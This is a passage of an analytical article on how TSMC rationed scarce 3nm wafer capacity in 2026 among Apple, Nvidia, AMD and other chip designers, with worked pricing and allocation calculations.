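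Newcomers are at a disadvantage because they need a purchase record to get wafers but can only build one by buying wafers. Cachon and Lariviere raise the same concern about car dealers, describing a Dodge dealer in Kellogg, Idaho, a town of 3,000 people, that sold 4,000 trucks a year, while a dealer in Boise received about 720 vehicles. Some carmakers make exceptions to help new dealers get started. Lariviere and Lu (2012) found in *Capacity Allocation over a Long Horizon* that a period of extremely low demand can wipe out an established buyer's lead.

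For TSMC, the result would also depend on which purchases it counted. Nvidia's accelerators moved to 3nm only with Rubin, so the company had a much shorter record on that node than Apple, Qualcomm or MediaTek. If TSMC counted only 3nm wafers, Nvidia would be closer to B or even C than to A. Nvidia can qualify as a favored long-term customer only if TSMC counts purchases on other nodes or rewards early commitments instead of past deliveries.

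### Why TSMC does not let the price decide

Rationing is necessary only because the price stays too low to balance supply and demand. Cachon and Lariviere note that a supplier free to change its price after seeing demand would never set it so low that orders exceeded capacity. TSMC's restraint on price therefore makes allocation so important. If some customers would pay much more for a wafer than TSMC charges, whoever gets that wafer receives something worth more than they paid.

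In July, Hariharan pointed out that memory makers had become more profitable than TSMC and asked how it thought about pricing. Wei joked that he was jealous of an 86 percent gross margin in memory (TSMC's was 67.7 percent that quarter). But he rejected sudden fourfold or fivefold price increases, saying that TSMC's customers could not survive such increases and "I don't want to squeeze them out from the market."

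A rough calculation suggests that the phone industry would have the most trouble if prices quadrupled. TSMC's revenue and press estimates of its capacity imply an average price of about $24,000 per 3nm wafer. Quadrupling that would add $72,000 per wafer, or roughly $110 for each of the approximately 640 phone processors on it, and more per usable chip after accounting for defects. Phone-chip designers would probably have to pass most of the increase on to phone makers, who were already struggling with expensive memory.

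The same increase would add about $5,000 to $12,000 to the cost of a Rubin, assuming 6 to 15 per wafer. But accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars at high margins, and their buyers badly want more of them, so Wei's warning is more convincing for phone chips than for accelerators. If TSMC let the price balance supply and demand, AI companies would probably outbid many phone and PC chip designers, much as they would if TSMC put the most valuable use first. Holding prices down protects customers with lower margins, as long as TSMC still gives them wafers.

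Wei makes moderate pricing look like the only sensible option by comparing it with a fourfold or fivefold increase. TSMC could have raised prices by 50 percent, for example. Nobody outside the company knows what price would end the shortage.

TSMC also has reasons besides its customers' survival to limit price increases. If it raised prices sharply once customers had finished their designs and could not leave quickly, they would be more cautious about choosing it for their next designs. Zhixin Liu notes that suppliers are often reluctant to change prices because rivals may respond. Samsung and Intel could use a large increase by TSMC to attract designs for later nodes.

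TSMC does raise prices, though. TechNode reported that TSMC was planning to raise 3nm prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026, citing the Chinese site Icsmart, which relied on unnamed industry insiders. Other press reports mentioned an increase of 3 to 6 percent from January 2027. TSMC has confirmed neither figure.

Even a 15 percent increase would probably be far too small to end the shortage. It would add $3,600 to the price of a wafer, or about $6 to a phone processor and $240 to $600 to a Rubin. If demand is 30 to 50 percent above supply, as the Deutsche Bank analyst assumed in July, customers would have to cut their requests by 23 to 33 percent, which they would be unlikely to do over a few dollars per phone.

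TSMC's profit margin does not show whether it raised its 3nm price. 3nm accounts for a third of revenue and the gross margin is 66 percent, so a 15 percent price increase would add about 1.6 percentage points to the margin. SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026) reports that TSMC forecast a margin of up to 67 percent for the fourth quarter, slightly below the second quarter's. But in July TSMC expected the start of 2nm production to lower its margin by 3 to 4 points in the second half of the year, which could hide the effect of a price increase.

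According to SETN, Wei said in October, amid market talk of large price increases, that wafer pricing was flexible and depended on the technology and where TSMC made the wafer. The supply chain sources in Chen's analysis of the October call attributed TSMC's bargaining power to its technology lead and manufacturing scale. TSMC can use that power without charging much more per wafer, for example by asking for prepayments or refusing cancellations, so money can still affect who gets capacity.

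### What each view predicts

Each of the three views roughly matches one or more of these rules. Putting long-term customers first resembles turn-and-earn. "No favorites" could mean the proportional rule or a rule that honors early commitments, as long as TSMC applies the rule to everyone. Putting AI first is a version of "most valuable use first".

The predictions below take "no favorites" to mean that TSMC honors every customer's early commitments first.

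| | Long-term customers first | Same rules for everyone | AI chips first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Gets its usual volume, and extra wafers before newer customers do | Gets what it committed to early, but late requests have no priority | Loses phone and PC wafers when AI customers want more |
| Established phone and PC chip designers | Keep roughly their usual volume | Face shortages mainly on late requests | Face the first cuts, even on volumes they had planned |
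| New AI chip designers | Wait behind older customers | Wait if they commit late, but no longer than an older customer that commits at the same time | Get wafers soon after their designs are ready |

The volume Apple committed to early is a poor test of loyalty, because both the first view and the second predict that TSMC will deliver it. Late requests are a better test. If Apple asked for more wafers in 2026 and got them while newer customers who had asked earlier waited, that would support the view that long-term customers come first. AI priority would be the best explanation if TSMC cut volumes Apple had already reserved and used the wafers for accelerators.

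If TSMC protects long-term customers, established phone and PC chip designers such as Qualcomm, MediaTek, Intel and AMD should be able to make about as many 3nm chips as before, though they may struggle to grow. If TSMC puts AI chips first, these companies should report shortages even of products they planned years ago. It would be stronger evidence of this if they had customers waiting and said they could not get wafers than if their output merely fell in a weak market, which would not be enough to show it.

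AMD and Intel also sell both PC and server processors. A designer with too few wafers would normally use them for its most profitable chips, whatever rule TSMC had applied to the company as a whole. A shortage limited to PC chips would therefore not by itself show that TSMC ranks products by their use, because the companies may have made that choice themselves.

Among new AI chip designers, the three views' predictions differ most for a company that has a finished accelerator and plenty of money but no history with TSMC. However, such a company might buy through Broadcom or another established firm that designs AI chips for other companies. The wafers would then come out of that firm's allocation, so the new company's quick success would be weak evidence of how TSMC treats new customers.

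The clearest test would be a case where a long-standing customer with a phone chip and a new customer with an AI accelerator asked for additional 3nm wafers in the same month, on the same terms. TSMC would serve the long-standing customer first if it favors long-term customers, and the new one first if it favors AI chips. If it applies equal rules, it would fill the same percentage of each request.

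## What happened to Apple and Nvidia

For about ten years, Apple was the main reason TSMC kept building new fabs. Culpium reports that TSMC's sales would have fallen in 2018 if Apple had not increased its purchases. TSMC has made chips for Apple for about 15 years and makes them in at least a dozen fabs. Nvidia has been a customer for longer, but became one of the largest only with the AI boom.

In January 2026, Culpium reported, citing sources, that Wei had visited Apple's headquarters the previous August and told executives to accept the largest price increase in years. The sources also said that Apple now had to fight for capacity because AI chips from Nvidia and AMD were taking up more of TSMC's wafers. Wang described the same shift in DigiTimes a few days later. Culpium did not say how many wafers Apple had requested or received, but before the end of the month Apple itself said it was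 short of 3nm chips.

### Which Apple products ran short

On Apple's January 29 earnings call, Cook said that iPhone supply was constrained (transcribed in Snell, 2026, *This is Tim*). Atif Malik of Citi was surprised, because Apple generally gets its share "at the big foundry", and assumed that the problem was advanced packaging. Cook corrected him, saying the limit was advanced nodes, "like three nanometer to be specific".

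Apple gave much the same explanation until the end of its fiscal year in September. The table combines the later calls with 财联社's *苹果财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the November call. Growth figures are year over year.

| Quarter | Products in short supply | Main cause, according to Apple | iPhone revenue growth | Mac revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | Mostly iPhones, some Macs | Advanced nodes | 22% | 6% |
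| April–June 2026 | Mostly Macs, some iPhones and iPads | Advanced nodes | 22% | 29% |
| July–September 2026 | iPhones, Macs and iPads | Advanced nodes | 17% | 24% |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | Macs and iPads | Memory | | |

In April, Cook said he expected the supply of the Mac mini and Mac Studio to take several months to catch up with demand, according to the transcript on Snell's news site, Six Colors (2026). Customers were buying these two desktops to run AI agents sooner than Apple had predicted. The MacBook Neo, a new and cheaper laptop, was also selling faster than expected.

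The shortage was at its worst in the summer. Liu reported in DigiTimes that Cook had called scarce advanced capacity the biggest limit on Apple's expansion. Cook's claim is narrower in the July 30 transcript published in *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026). He called advanced nodes "the primary supply constraint now", which ranks them above Apple's other supply problems but does not compare them with other limits on its growth.

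Exchange rates were also slowing Apple's revenue growth. Revenue had grown 16 percent in the June quarter, and the company forecast growth of 9 to 11 percent for the September quarter. Finance chief Kevan Parekh attributed about 2.5 points of the slowdown to exchange rates and nearly all the rest to worsening supply. At the midpoint of the forecast, supply would account for about 3.5 points, or $3.6 billion in lost revenue. Revenue actually grew 12 percent, so by the same reasoning the loss was closer to $1.5 billion. Both figures cover only the worsening of the shortage after June. The total loss must have been higher, since Apple was already short of chips in the spring.

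### Separating 3nm, 2nm and memory

Cook mentioned 3nm by name only in January. He later spoke of "advanced nodes", and by July Apple was also preparing phones with 2nm processors, so the shortage he predicted for the summer could have involved both 3nm and 2nm.

Apple's comments in November suggest that 3nm capacity was tighter than 2nm. Chen (2026), in *Apple says 2nm transition is easing its advanced-node chip constraints*, reports that leading-edge capacity was still Apple's main constraint in the quarter that ended on September 26, but that the problem was easing as more products moved to 2nm. Apple's newest phone and Mac processors, the A20 Pro and M6, use 2nm, which takes pressure off the older nodes, according to Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026). DigiTimes had reported in May that this would happen. Liu, in *TSMC's 3nm crunch will keep Apple Mac supply constrained*, expected Macs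 to stay scarce until 2nm production increased.

Memory was a separate problem that raised Apple's costs for most of the year but, by Cook's account, was not the main limit on how many devices Apple could make. In July, he compared memory prices to a "hundred-year flood" and said Apple had reluctantly raised its own prices. By November, memory was also limiting output. *Apple Expects Memory Shortages to Limit Mac and iPad Holiday Supply* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Apple expected memory to limit supply of Macs and iPads in the holiday quarter even as advanced chips became easier to get.

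Macs were in short supply throughout 2026, but for different reasons at different times. The shortages up to September are evidence of how TSMC treated Apple, but the holiday shortage mostly isn't. The shortage of the iPhone Duo, Apple's new folding phone, would be evidence only if processors turn out to be the cause. AppleInsider's *Apple still can't meet iPhone Duo demand* (2026) reports that John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive in September, would not say when supply of the phone would catch up.

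### Apple's own explanation

On the July call, Cook attributed the shortage to "a demand forecast issue" rather than to TSMC, saying that iPhones and Macs were selling far better than Apple had expected. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked whether Apple might add another chip supplier to relieve the shortage. Cook replied that "this isn't a partner or supplier issue".

He had reasons to say so even if it was only partly true. Apple depends on TSMC for its most important chips, and investors would rather hear that a product is too popular than that its maker has lost priority at TSMC. *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease* (Liu, 2026) cites supply chain sources who said that Apple was less confident about sales of its 2026 products than its presentation suggested. But those doubts concern the newer products, many of which use 2nm chips, so they reveal little about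 demand for the iPhone 17 models that were short of 3nm processors in the winter and spring.

Sales figures support Cook. According to SemiAnalysis, Apple had ordered enough 3nm chips for growth of only a few percent in 2026. Its iPhone revenue then grew 22 percent in each of the next two quarters. If Apple had planned for 5 percent growth and sold 22 percent more phones, it needed about 16 percent more processors than planned. The true figure is probably lower, because revenue also rises when customers choose more expensive models.

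Apple seems to have obtained many of those extra processors, since it could not have sold the phones without them. Some could have come from stock, but Cook said in January that Apple ended the December quarter with very little inventory in its sales channels. In July he said that Apple had been "pulling supply ahead", or taking deliveries earlier than scheduled, and that there was a limit to this.

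Early deliveries are only a weak sign that TSMC was accommodating Apple. Other phone makers may have given up slots as their sales weakened, in which case TSMC could have helped Apple without making anyone wait.

It is surprising that Apple did not order more processors in the first place, because having too many is cheap compared with having too few. At about $24,000 per 3nm wafer and 640 phone processors on each, a processor uses around $38 worth of wafer. A phone that sold for $900 would earn Apple about $360 at the 40 percent gross margin it reported on products in the June quarter. The ordering formula that Lee and colleagues used for a buyer who expects no rationing compares these two costs:

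360 / (360 + 38) ≈ 0.90

By this measure, Apple should have ordered enough processors to have a 90 percent chance of meeting demand. The calculation leaves out defects, packaging and the other parts that a phone needs, but only large changes would reverse the result. Either demand was far outside the range Apple had considered, or TSMC would not accept a larger order. Cook's explanation implies the first, but the second is also possible because TSMC's 3nm lines were already full when Apple discovered its mistake.

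### What Apple secured

Apple's best-documented success is in securing 2nm capacity. *TSMC's advanced chip capacity is booked out through 2028* (Çıtak, 2026) reports an unattributed estimate that Apple holds more than half of TSMC's early 2nm capacity for 2026 and 2027. The figure is plausible because Apple also had a large share of earlier nodes at launch.

By a rough calculation, Apple's move to 2nm could have freed a useful amount of 3nm capacity, both for its own older products and for other customers. TSMC's 2nm revenue was at most $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Çıtak gives an expected price of more than $30,000 a wafer, so TSMC sold at most about 41,000 2nm wafers a month. If Apple took half, it received around 20,000 a month. The same number of 3nm wafers would be about an eighth of the 3nm capacity reported in the press.

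Apple's large share of 2nm capacity is weaker evidence of favoritism than it looks. In 2026, the main AI accelerators from Nvidia, Google and Amazon were on 3nm or older nodes, so Apple had less competition for 2nm. Apple also had to commit to the node years in advance, so TSMC would have given it much of the early output under any policy of honoring early commitments.

Apple also buys chips made in Arizona. Cook said in July that Apple would source more than 100 million components there in 2026, and he praised how "that fab" had increased its output. He presumably meant TSMC's first Arizona fab, though he did not name the owner. These chips did not directly relieve the 3nm shortage, because TSMC does not expect to produce 3nm chips in volume in Arizona until 2027.

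### Which company is TSMC's larger customer

Culpium estimated in January that Nvidia had probably been TSMC's largest customer in at least one or two quarters of 2025. When Culpium asked about the change in rank, TSMC's finance chief replied, "We don't discuss that."

TSMC's annual report later made a closer estimate possible. The table multiplies Customer A's and Customer B's shares of revenue by TSMC's total revenue, which was about $90 billion in 2024 and $122 billion in 2025.

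| | Purchases in 2024 | Purchases in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | $10.8 billion (12%) | $23.2 billion (19%) | 115% |
| Customer B | $19.8 billion (22%) | $20.7 billion (17%) | 5% |

Customers A and B are almost certainly Nvidia and Apple, respectively. Culpium expected Nvidia's sales to rise 62 percent in its fiscal year to January 2026, and Apple's product sales to rise 3.6 percent in 2025. Apple's final quarter was stronger than expected, but not by nearly enough to explain a doubling of its chip purchases. If these identifications are right, Nvidia was TSMC's largest customer for the whole of 2025 and accounted for almost 40 percent of TSMC's growth that year, compared with about 3 percent for Apple.

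Kundojjala and colleagues' estimate that Apple spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025 fits less well, because it is closer to Customer A's total. But if Apple were Customer A, it would have bought only $10.8 billion of chips in 2024, and some other company would have bought nearly twice as much. Their estimate was more likely about $3 billion too high.

Nvidia's lead probably widened in 2026. TSMC's forecast of 44 percent growth implies 2026 revenue of about $176 billion. If Nvidia kept its 19 percent share, it would buy about $33 billion of chips and packaging. Apple would have to increase its purchases by 60 percent to match that, but TSMC's smartphone revenue in the third quarter was roughly flat from a year earlier.

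Nvidia's rank is a poor guide to 3nm allocation in 2025, however, because its AI accelerators still used the older 5nm generation. Apple almost certainly bought far more 3nm wafers that year. Nvidia could become TSMC's largest customer without taking any 3nm capacity from Apple. The two began competing for 3nm on a large scale only when Rubin went into production.

### How Nvidia got its 3nm wafers

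TSMC was preparing for Nvidia's 3nm demand before the shortage became widely known. Chen and Chen reported in *Nvidia and Apple compete for TSMC capacity, targeting A16 and A14 nodes* on December 1, 2025, that TSMC was increasing 3nm production in Tainan to meet the long-term needs of customers such as Nvidia. This fits Patel's account that Nvidia secured so much capacity because it made non-cancellable commitments earlier than Google or Amazon.

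Nvidia can afford to commit early. According to Culpium, its gross margin is above 70 percent, so a chip that goes unsold costs it much less than a missed sale. At the end of October 2025, Nvidia could have written off its entire inventory and still had a gross margin close to TSMC's. It also owns few expensive factories, and its capital spending was 2.5 percent of revenue in 2024, compared with more than 33 percent for TSMC.

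These figures suggest that Nvidia may have succeeded because its high margins let it promise to buy a large number of wafers before it knew whether it would need them, which has little to do with loyalty or AI. AMD or a young company might sell a similar accelerator but be less able to survive ordering too many wafers. On this explanation, TSMC gave Nvidia wafers because Nvidia took the risk first, and any customer that made the same promise at the same time might have received the same treatment.

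Even Nvidia probably did not get all the capacity it wanted. According to Culpium, the technology analyst Benedict Evans criticized TSMC for being "unwilling/unable to expand capacity fast enough to meet Nvidia's book". Culpium argued that this was unfair because TSMC would bear the cost of empty fabs if demand fell, but it also wrote that both Huang and Cook had to beg Wei for wafers.

### Whether TSMC served them first

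Apple may have had priority despite its shortage, since other customers may have had worse shortages. Record sales don't prove that it had priority, because Apple may have ordered more in advance than other companies did.

The most relevant comparison is between requests for extra wafers made at about the same time, and Google's request for more TPUs in late 2025 can be roughly compared with Apple's situation. Patel says TSMC could offer Google perhaps 5 to 10 percent more. At about that time, Apple was learning that its iPhone forecast had been too low. If Apple then obtained most of the 16 percent of extra processors in the calculation above, it did better than Google.

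That would support the view that long-term customers come first, but the comparison is uncertain. Apple's figure depends on an assumed plan for 5 percent growth and includes chips from stock and early deliveries. Google's figure comes from Patel's reconstruction of a private conversation. The two requests may also have been very different in size, so a 16 percent increase for one customer could require fewer wafers than a 10 percent increase for another.

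In September, while Apple was still short of advanced chips, DigiTimes reported that Amazon had received additional 3nm capacity after expanding its AI designs. This suggests that Apple did not have an absolute claim to the next available wafer. But Amazon may have reserved the capacity long before, and Apple may have been about to move the affected products to 2nm.

AI demand very likely made Apple's shortage worse. Apple had reportedly been able to adjust its capacity during the year, but in 2026 Cook said repeatedly that the supply chain was less flexible than normal. He attributed this partly to Apple's own growth. Much of the rest was probably due to AI chips, which were filling production lines that might once have had room for a late order. Apple would have lost that flexibility even if TSMC had given AI chips no priority.

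Some of Apple's extra demand also came from AI, because customers were buying Mac minis and Mac Studios to run it. The shortage of these computers is therefore weak evidence that AI and consumer products were simply competing for capacity.

If TSMC put AI chips first, it would have taken wafers from Apple when AI customers wanted more. Cook's explanation implies that TSMC did not take wafers Apple had already reserved, and Apple's sales growth makes a deep cut unlikely. Apple's experience best fits a policy of honoring early commitments and making late requests wait, regardless of the customer. Ruling out a preference for Apple would require knowing how long other customers waited for wafers they requested in the same months.

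## What happened to companies that could not get enough

Apple told investors in January 2026 that it was short of 3nm chips. Other companies also reported shortages that year, but usually in broader terms, so it is harder to tell whether TSMC's limited 3nm capacity caused them.

### Who was short

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told reporters in Taipei on October 6 that "we need more advanced wafer capacity", according to AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). She also said demand for computing chips still exceeded supply, according to Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026). Su did not name a node, and AMD needs both 3nm and 2nm for its accelerators. AMD was also planning three to five years ahead, so she was partly talking about capacity that TSMC has yet to build.

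Broadcom complained in March that TSMC was nearing its capacity limits, but did not single out 3nm. Broadcom works with Google on the TPU, which uses 3nm, so a shortage at Broadcom could also limit Google.

Shortages cost Intel at least a billion dollars in sales, according to a summary of an Intel earnings call by Dolphin Research, which covers company results for investors. Most of this is weak evidence about TSMC because the shortage was worst for Xeon server processors, which Intel makes in its own fabs. Intel's PC business was more exposed to TSMC. In January, Intel was moving its own wafers to data center chips and relying on outside foundries for PC chips, Tom's Hardware reported in *'We can't completely vacate the client market' says Intel*.

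*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that even Nvidia still faced shortages, as did other AI chipmakers, because TSMC's advanced-node and packaging capacity were both in short supply.

All of these companies are large, and smaller ones probably had the worst shortages. A small designer whose 3nm project TSMC declined in January may not hold public earnings calls where it could mention this. The press mentions such companies only as unnamed chip designers, like those DigiTimes cited in March.

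### Why a designer might refuse orders

A chip designer without a guaranteed supply of wafers may hesitate to accept orders even when demand is strong, because it promises chips long before it has them.

A server or phone maker plans a product around getting a fixed number of chips by a fixed date. The chip designer needs wafers months earlier, because the fab has to process them and another plant has to package and test the chips. If TSMC supplies fewer wafers than the designer expected, the designer still owes its customer the chips. It can't buy them elsewhere, because its design fits only one foundry's node. It may also have bought memory and packaging that it can no longer use.

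Suppose a customer orders 600,000 chips from a chip designer. The designer gets 600 working chips from each wafer, so it needs 1,000 wafers, but the foundry has promised only 700. The designer earns $40 on each chip it delivers and loses $60, in compensation and wasted parts, on each chip it promises but fails to deliver. It can accept the whole order or only the 420,000 chips it is sure it can deliver.

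| | Foundry supplies 700 wafers | Foundry supplies 1,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Designer accepts 420,000 chips | $16.8 million profit | $16.8 million profit |
| Designer accepts 600,000 chips | $6.0 million profit | $24.0 million profit |

Accepting the whole order pays off only if the chance of getting all 1,000 wafers is above 60 percent. In general, the threshold is L / (P + L), where P is the profit on a delivered chip and L is the loss on a missing one. If the profit were $300 instead of $40, the threshold would fall to 17 percent. A designer with high margins can therefore take orders that a designer of cheaper chips has to refuse, even if both are equally unsure of getting their wafers.

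A chip designer that gets 30 percent fewer wafers than it needs can lose an entire order. A phone maker is unlikely to design a phone around a processor it can get for only 70 percent of the phones it plans to sell, and it may choose another supplier for the whole model.

A chip designer that could not get enough capacity could also find it harder to get more later. TSMC checks demand with its customers' customers, and a designer that has turned orders away has less demand to show.

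### The move to 2nm

In January 2026, sources told TechNode that TSMC was pausing new 3nm projects and encouraging customers in early planning to consider 2nm. By Wei's estimates, preparing for an advanced node and then ramping up production takes three to five years, so a company that started in January would reach high volume between 2029 and 2031. All four of TSMC's new 3nm fabs should have started production by then. The advice probably helped TSMC more than those customers, because TSMC was building most of its new capacity in Taiwan for 2nm. An analyst cited by TechNode likewise said the aim was to improve future production schedules and costs.

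Phone-chip designers could move to 2nm sooner because they had started earlier. In January, TechNode already listed Qualcomm and MediaTek alongside Apple as major 2nm customers. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reports that by July, phone-chip makers were moving their flagship products to 2nm together, mainly to avoid the heavily booked 3nm node and secure more supply.

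The 2026 shortage can't have been the original reason, though, because designers of a 2nm phone chip due in 2026 must have begun preparing by about 2023 or 2024, going by Wei's timetable. More likely, they had already planned the move, then shifted more products or ordered more 2nm wafers because of the shortage.

This response produced chips in volume. TSMC's 2nm revenue in the third quarter implies at most about 41,000 wafers a month. If Apple took half, about 20,000 a month were left for everyone else. That is enough for about 13 million phone processors of 100 square millimeters, before subtracting defective ones. Qualcomm and MediaTek must have received fewer than that, because AMD's new accelerators also use 2nm.

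Moving from 3nm to 2nm would add about $9 to the cost of a phone processor of the same size, at $24,000 for a 3nm wafer and $30,000 for a 2nm one. Makers of expensive phones can absorb that fairly easily, but it is harder for makers of cheaper phones, who are already paying much more for memory.

Moving to 2nm is not a lasting solution either. Liu's July article already described pressure from cloud AI on 2nm capacity. TSMC will expand that capacity in 2027, but for AI as well as phones. If more accelerators move to 2nm, phone-chip designers will have to compete with them again, on a more expensive node.

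### Keeping older products on sale

In March, Chiam and colleagues predicted that some customers without enough 3nm capacity would have to sell existing products for longer. No well-documented case of this has surfaced.

A company that could not get enough 3nm capacity would be hard to recognize. A phone maker that reuses last year's processor may be trying to offset the cost of memory, or may expect weak sales. Nvidia is still selling many of its older Blackwell accelerators, but their more mature supply chain may be enough to explain this.

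Keeping an old product helps only if it uses a different node. A 3nm chip designed in 2024 takes up as much 3nm capacity as a new one of the same size. Going back to a 5nm chip would avoid the 3nm queue, but TSMC is converting some of its 5nm tools to 3nm work, so 5nm capacity could become scarcer too.

### Having Samsung or Intel make the chips

The shortage was forcing some major customers to consider moving orders to Samsung and Intel, according to *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026), a February summary from the chip research firm TechInsights. TechInsights also reported that customers had booked all of TSMC's 3nm capacity through 2026 and 2027. Considering a move commits a customer to very little, and letting TSMC hear about it may help in negotiations.

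Samsung has won orders, including a share of Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips and Nvidia's LPU. The LPU is better evidence of volume, because a design win such as Tesla's can come long before large deliveries. But neither company is known to have gone to Samsung because TSMC refused it 3nm wafers. Nvidia is a customer TSMC supposedly favors, so its use of Samsung is a poor example of what happens to companies that can't get enough capacity.

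Very little 3nm work has gone to other foundries. The chip industry blogger Daniel Nenni, who writes admiringly of TSMC, puts the 3nm market outside the company at "next to zero" (Nenni (2026), in *TSMC to Elon Musk*). He argues that a designer on TSMC's 5nm can move to TSMC's 3nm more easily than to Samsung's 4nm, and much more easily than to Samsung's 3nm or 2nm, which use a different type of transistor. A designer may therefore prefer to wait for TSMC even when its lines are full. At 2nm, Nenni thinks Intel and Samsung could offer real alternatives.

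Intel's foundry had mostly attracted interest rather than commitments. In the *INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Intel said that several customers were "actively evaluating" 14A, a future process, and that it expected the first design commitments in 2026. Dolphin Research's summary places them between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. Intel had released an early version of the 14A design kit, and customers were waiting for a more complete one before choosing products and volumes. In early December, 凤凰网 reported that Intel's foundry had still not announced a major outside customer.

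Even a customer ready to use Intel's current processes might have struggled to get much capacity in 2026, because Intel needed it for its own products. On Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call*, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said the conversation about Intel had changed in a year from whether it could survive to how quickly it could add capacity.

Intel may have eased the 3nm shortage a little by making more of its own chips. Two of its earlier generations of PC processors used TSMC's 3nm, while newer ones such as Panther Lake use Intel's own 18A process. Intel reported that 18A output rose meaningfully in the second quarter. This is a documented case of a company that bought a kind of chip from TSMC on 3nm and then made that kind in volume elsewhere. But Intel had planned 18A long before the shortage, and few chip designers own a fab.

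Intel appears to be learning from the shortage. It said on its first-quarter call that it was placing more of its own future products on 14A, and that this gave it better control over supply while advanced wafers were scarce.

### Having other companies do the packaging

Packaging was easier to move away from TSMC. Chen's July article describes demand spilling over from TSMC to assembly and testing companies and other foundries. ASE and Amkor had already taken on CoWoS work, so moving packaging elsewhere produced real volume.

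Intel is also gaining packaging business. Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon are adopting EMIB, Intel's rival to CoWoS, to different degrees for their TPU and Trainium chips. According to Dolphin Research, Intel's packaging backlog points to demand worth several billion dollars a year, and the company is expanding its plants in Malaysia. The backlog is stronger evidence than customers' interest in 14A because it consists of orders, but Intel has yet to fill them, so it does not show how many chips Intel has packaged.

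None of this helps a designer that lacks 3nm wafers. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC planned its packaging capacity around the limited supply of 3nm wafers, since it has no reason to build packaging lines for chips it cannot make.

Outside packaging could still help customers leave TSMC later. If Google and Amazon learn to work with Intel on packaging, they may find it less risky to have Intel make a chip. Outside packaging could also help with chips made in Arizona, which, as 凤凰网 notes, still have to go to Taiwan for TSMC's advanced packaging.

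### Musk's Terafab

Elon Musk's companies have proposed the most ambitious response, which is to build their own fab. In early October, Musk confirmed that they were discussing the project, called Terafab, with TSMC (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*). Intel was the only other named partner, and all the chips were to go to Musk's Tesla, SpaceX and xAI.

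TSMC first acknowledged the talks on October 15 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*). On that day's earnings call, Wei said that various arrangements for using the plant's capacity were possible, but that TSMC had to operate the plant (张). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* places the project in Texas, where TSMC was also considering sites for its own expansion.

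The talks have not yet produced an agreement. A fab started in October 2026 could not relieve the present shortage, because by Wei's timetable it would be ready between late 2028 and late 2029 and would then need another one or two years to ramp up.

If Musk's companies kept all the output, other designers would benefit only when those companies ordered fewer wafers from TSMC's other fabs. TSMC's interest in the capacity suggests it might want some for other customers, but Wei did not say so.

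Terafab could still matter to the dispute over allocation. TSMC is short of cleanroom space, which neither a long relationship nor an ordinary prepayment can quickly provide, and Musk's companies are proposing to build some. If TSMC agreed, those companies could gain capacity by reducing the shortage instead of moving ahead of other customers.

TSMC's demand to run the plant makes sense because its manufacturing methods are its main advantage over Intel, and it would not want to use them in a fab that Intel helped operate.

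### Amazon's extra capacity and AMD's request

Two cases don't fit the simple story in which Apple and Nvidia get their wafers and everyone else goes without.

Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, obtained more 3nm capacity in 2026. Chen's September report in DigiTimes describes this as part of a wider change in how TSMC allocated advanced capacity, in response to changes in major customers' orders and in supply arrangements for wafers and packaging. Customers' shares were therefore not fixed for the year, and a company other than Apple or Nvidia could gain capacity.

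How much Amazon gained is unclear because Chen doesn't report the number of wafers. Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. The increase came with additional tape-outs, and a newly taped-out chip normally needs testing before volume production, so some of the added capacity may be for 2027, when TSMC's first new 3nm fab in Tainan is due to open. Amazon was also not a newcomer, since Trainium3 is the third generation of its accelerator. The case is evidence that companies other than Nvidia and Apple could get more wafers, but it does not show that TSMC ignores a customer's history.

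AMD's case does not fit easily with the view that TSMC puts long-term customers first, or with the view that it puts AI chips first. AMD is a large, established customer that sells AI accelerators, yet Su said in October that it needed more wafers, and in December she asked Wei for some in front of an audience.

The December request is weak evidence by itself, because Su was answering Wei's joke that he had no wafers left, and asking for more was also a compliment to the host. Her October statement is more informative, but in the same conversation she said AMD had increased its supply during 2026 and would increase it substantially in 2027.

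AMD had fewer chips than it could have sold, but it had many more than the year before and was growing fast. AMD (2026) reported in August that its revenue rose from $10.3 billion in the first quarter to a record $11.5 billion in the second, when data center revenue more than doubled from a year earlier. After the first quarter, according to AMD, Su had said she expected server growth to speed up "as we scale supply to meet demand".

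Not all of that growth depended on 3nm. According to 凤凰网, Su said at the December ceremony that AMD had shipped millions of its top server processors from Arizona. TSMC does not expect to make 3nm chips there in volume until the third quarter of 2027, so those processors must use an older node.

A public request for more wafers therefore doesn't show that TSMC neglected AMD. AMD may have received all the wafers it had committed to buy and then found that it could sell more, much as Apple did. A statement from AMD that TSMC had failed to deliver reserved wafers would have been stronger evidence of neglect.

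### Whether the shortage protects Nvidia

A shortage could protect Nvidia from competitors, because even a rival with a good accelerator can't take many of its customers without wafers. If Google can't get enough wafers for its TPUs, it may have to buy more Nvidia chips. Nvidia can then show TSMC more demand and commit to more wafers for the following year.

SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2027 fit this argument. The firm expects AI chips to use 86 percent of 3nm output and Nvidia alone to use more than 70 percent, so Nvidia would have at least 81 percent of the 3nm wafers that go to AI.

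However, Nvidia's competitors are growing quickly. Chiam and colleagues expected the output of Google's and Amazon's accelerators to rise steeply in 2026. AMD more than doubled its data center revenue, although that includes server processors as well as accelerators.

The shortage could be holding these competitors back even though they are growing fast. Suppose Nvidia received 80,000 wafers last year and its competitors received 20,000. This year Nvidia wants 120,000 and its competitors want 80,000, but the foundry can't fill every order and Nvidia made larger commitments early on.

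| | Last year | This year without a shortage | This year with a shortage |
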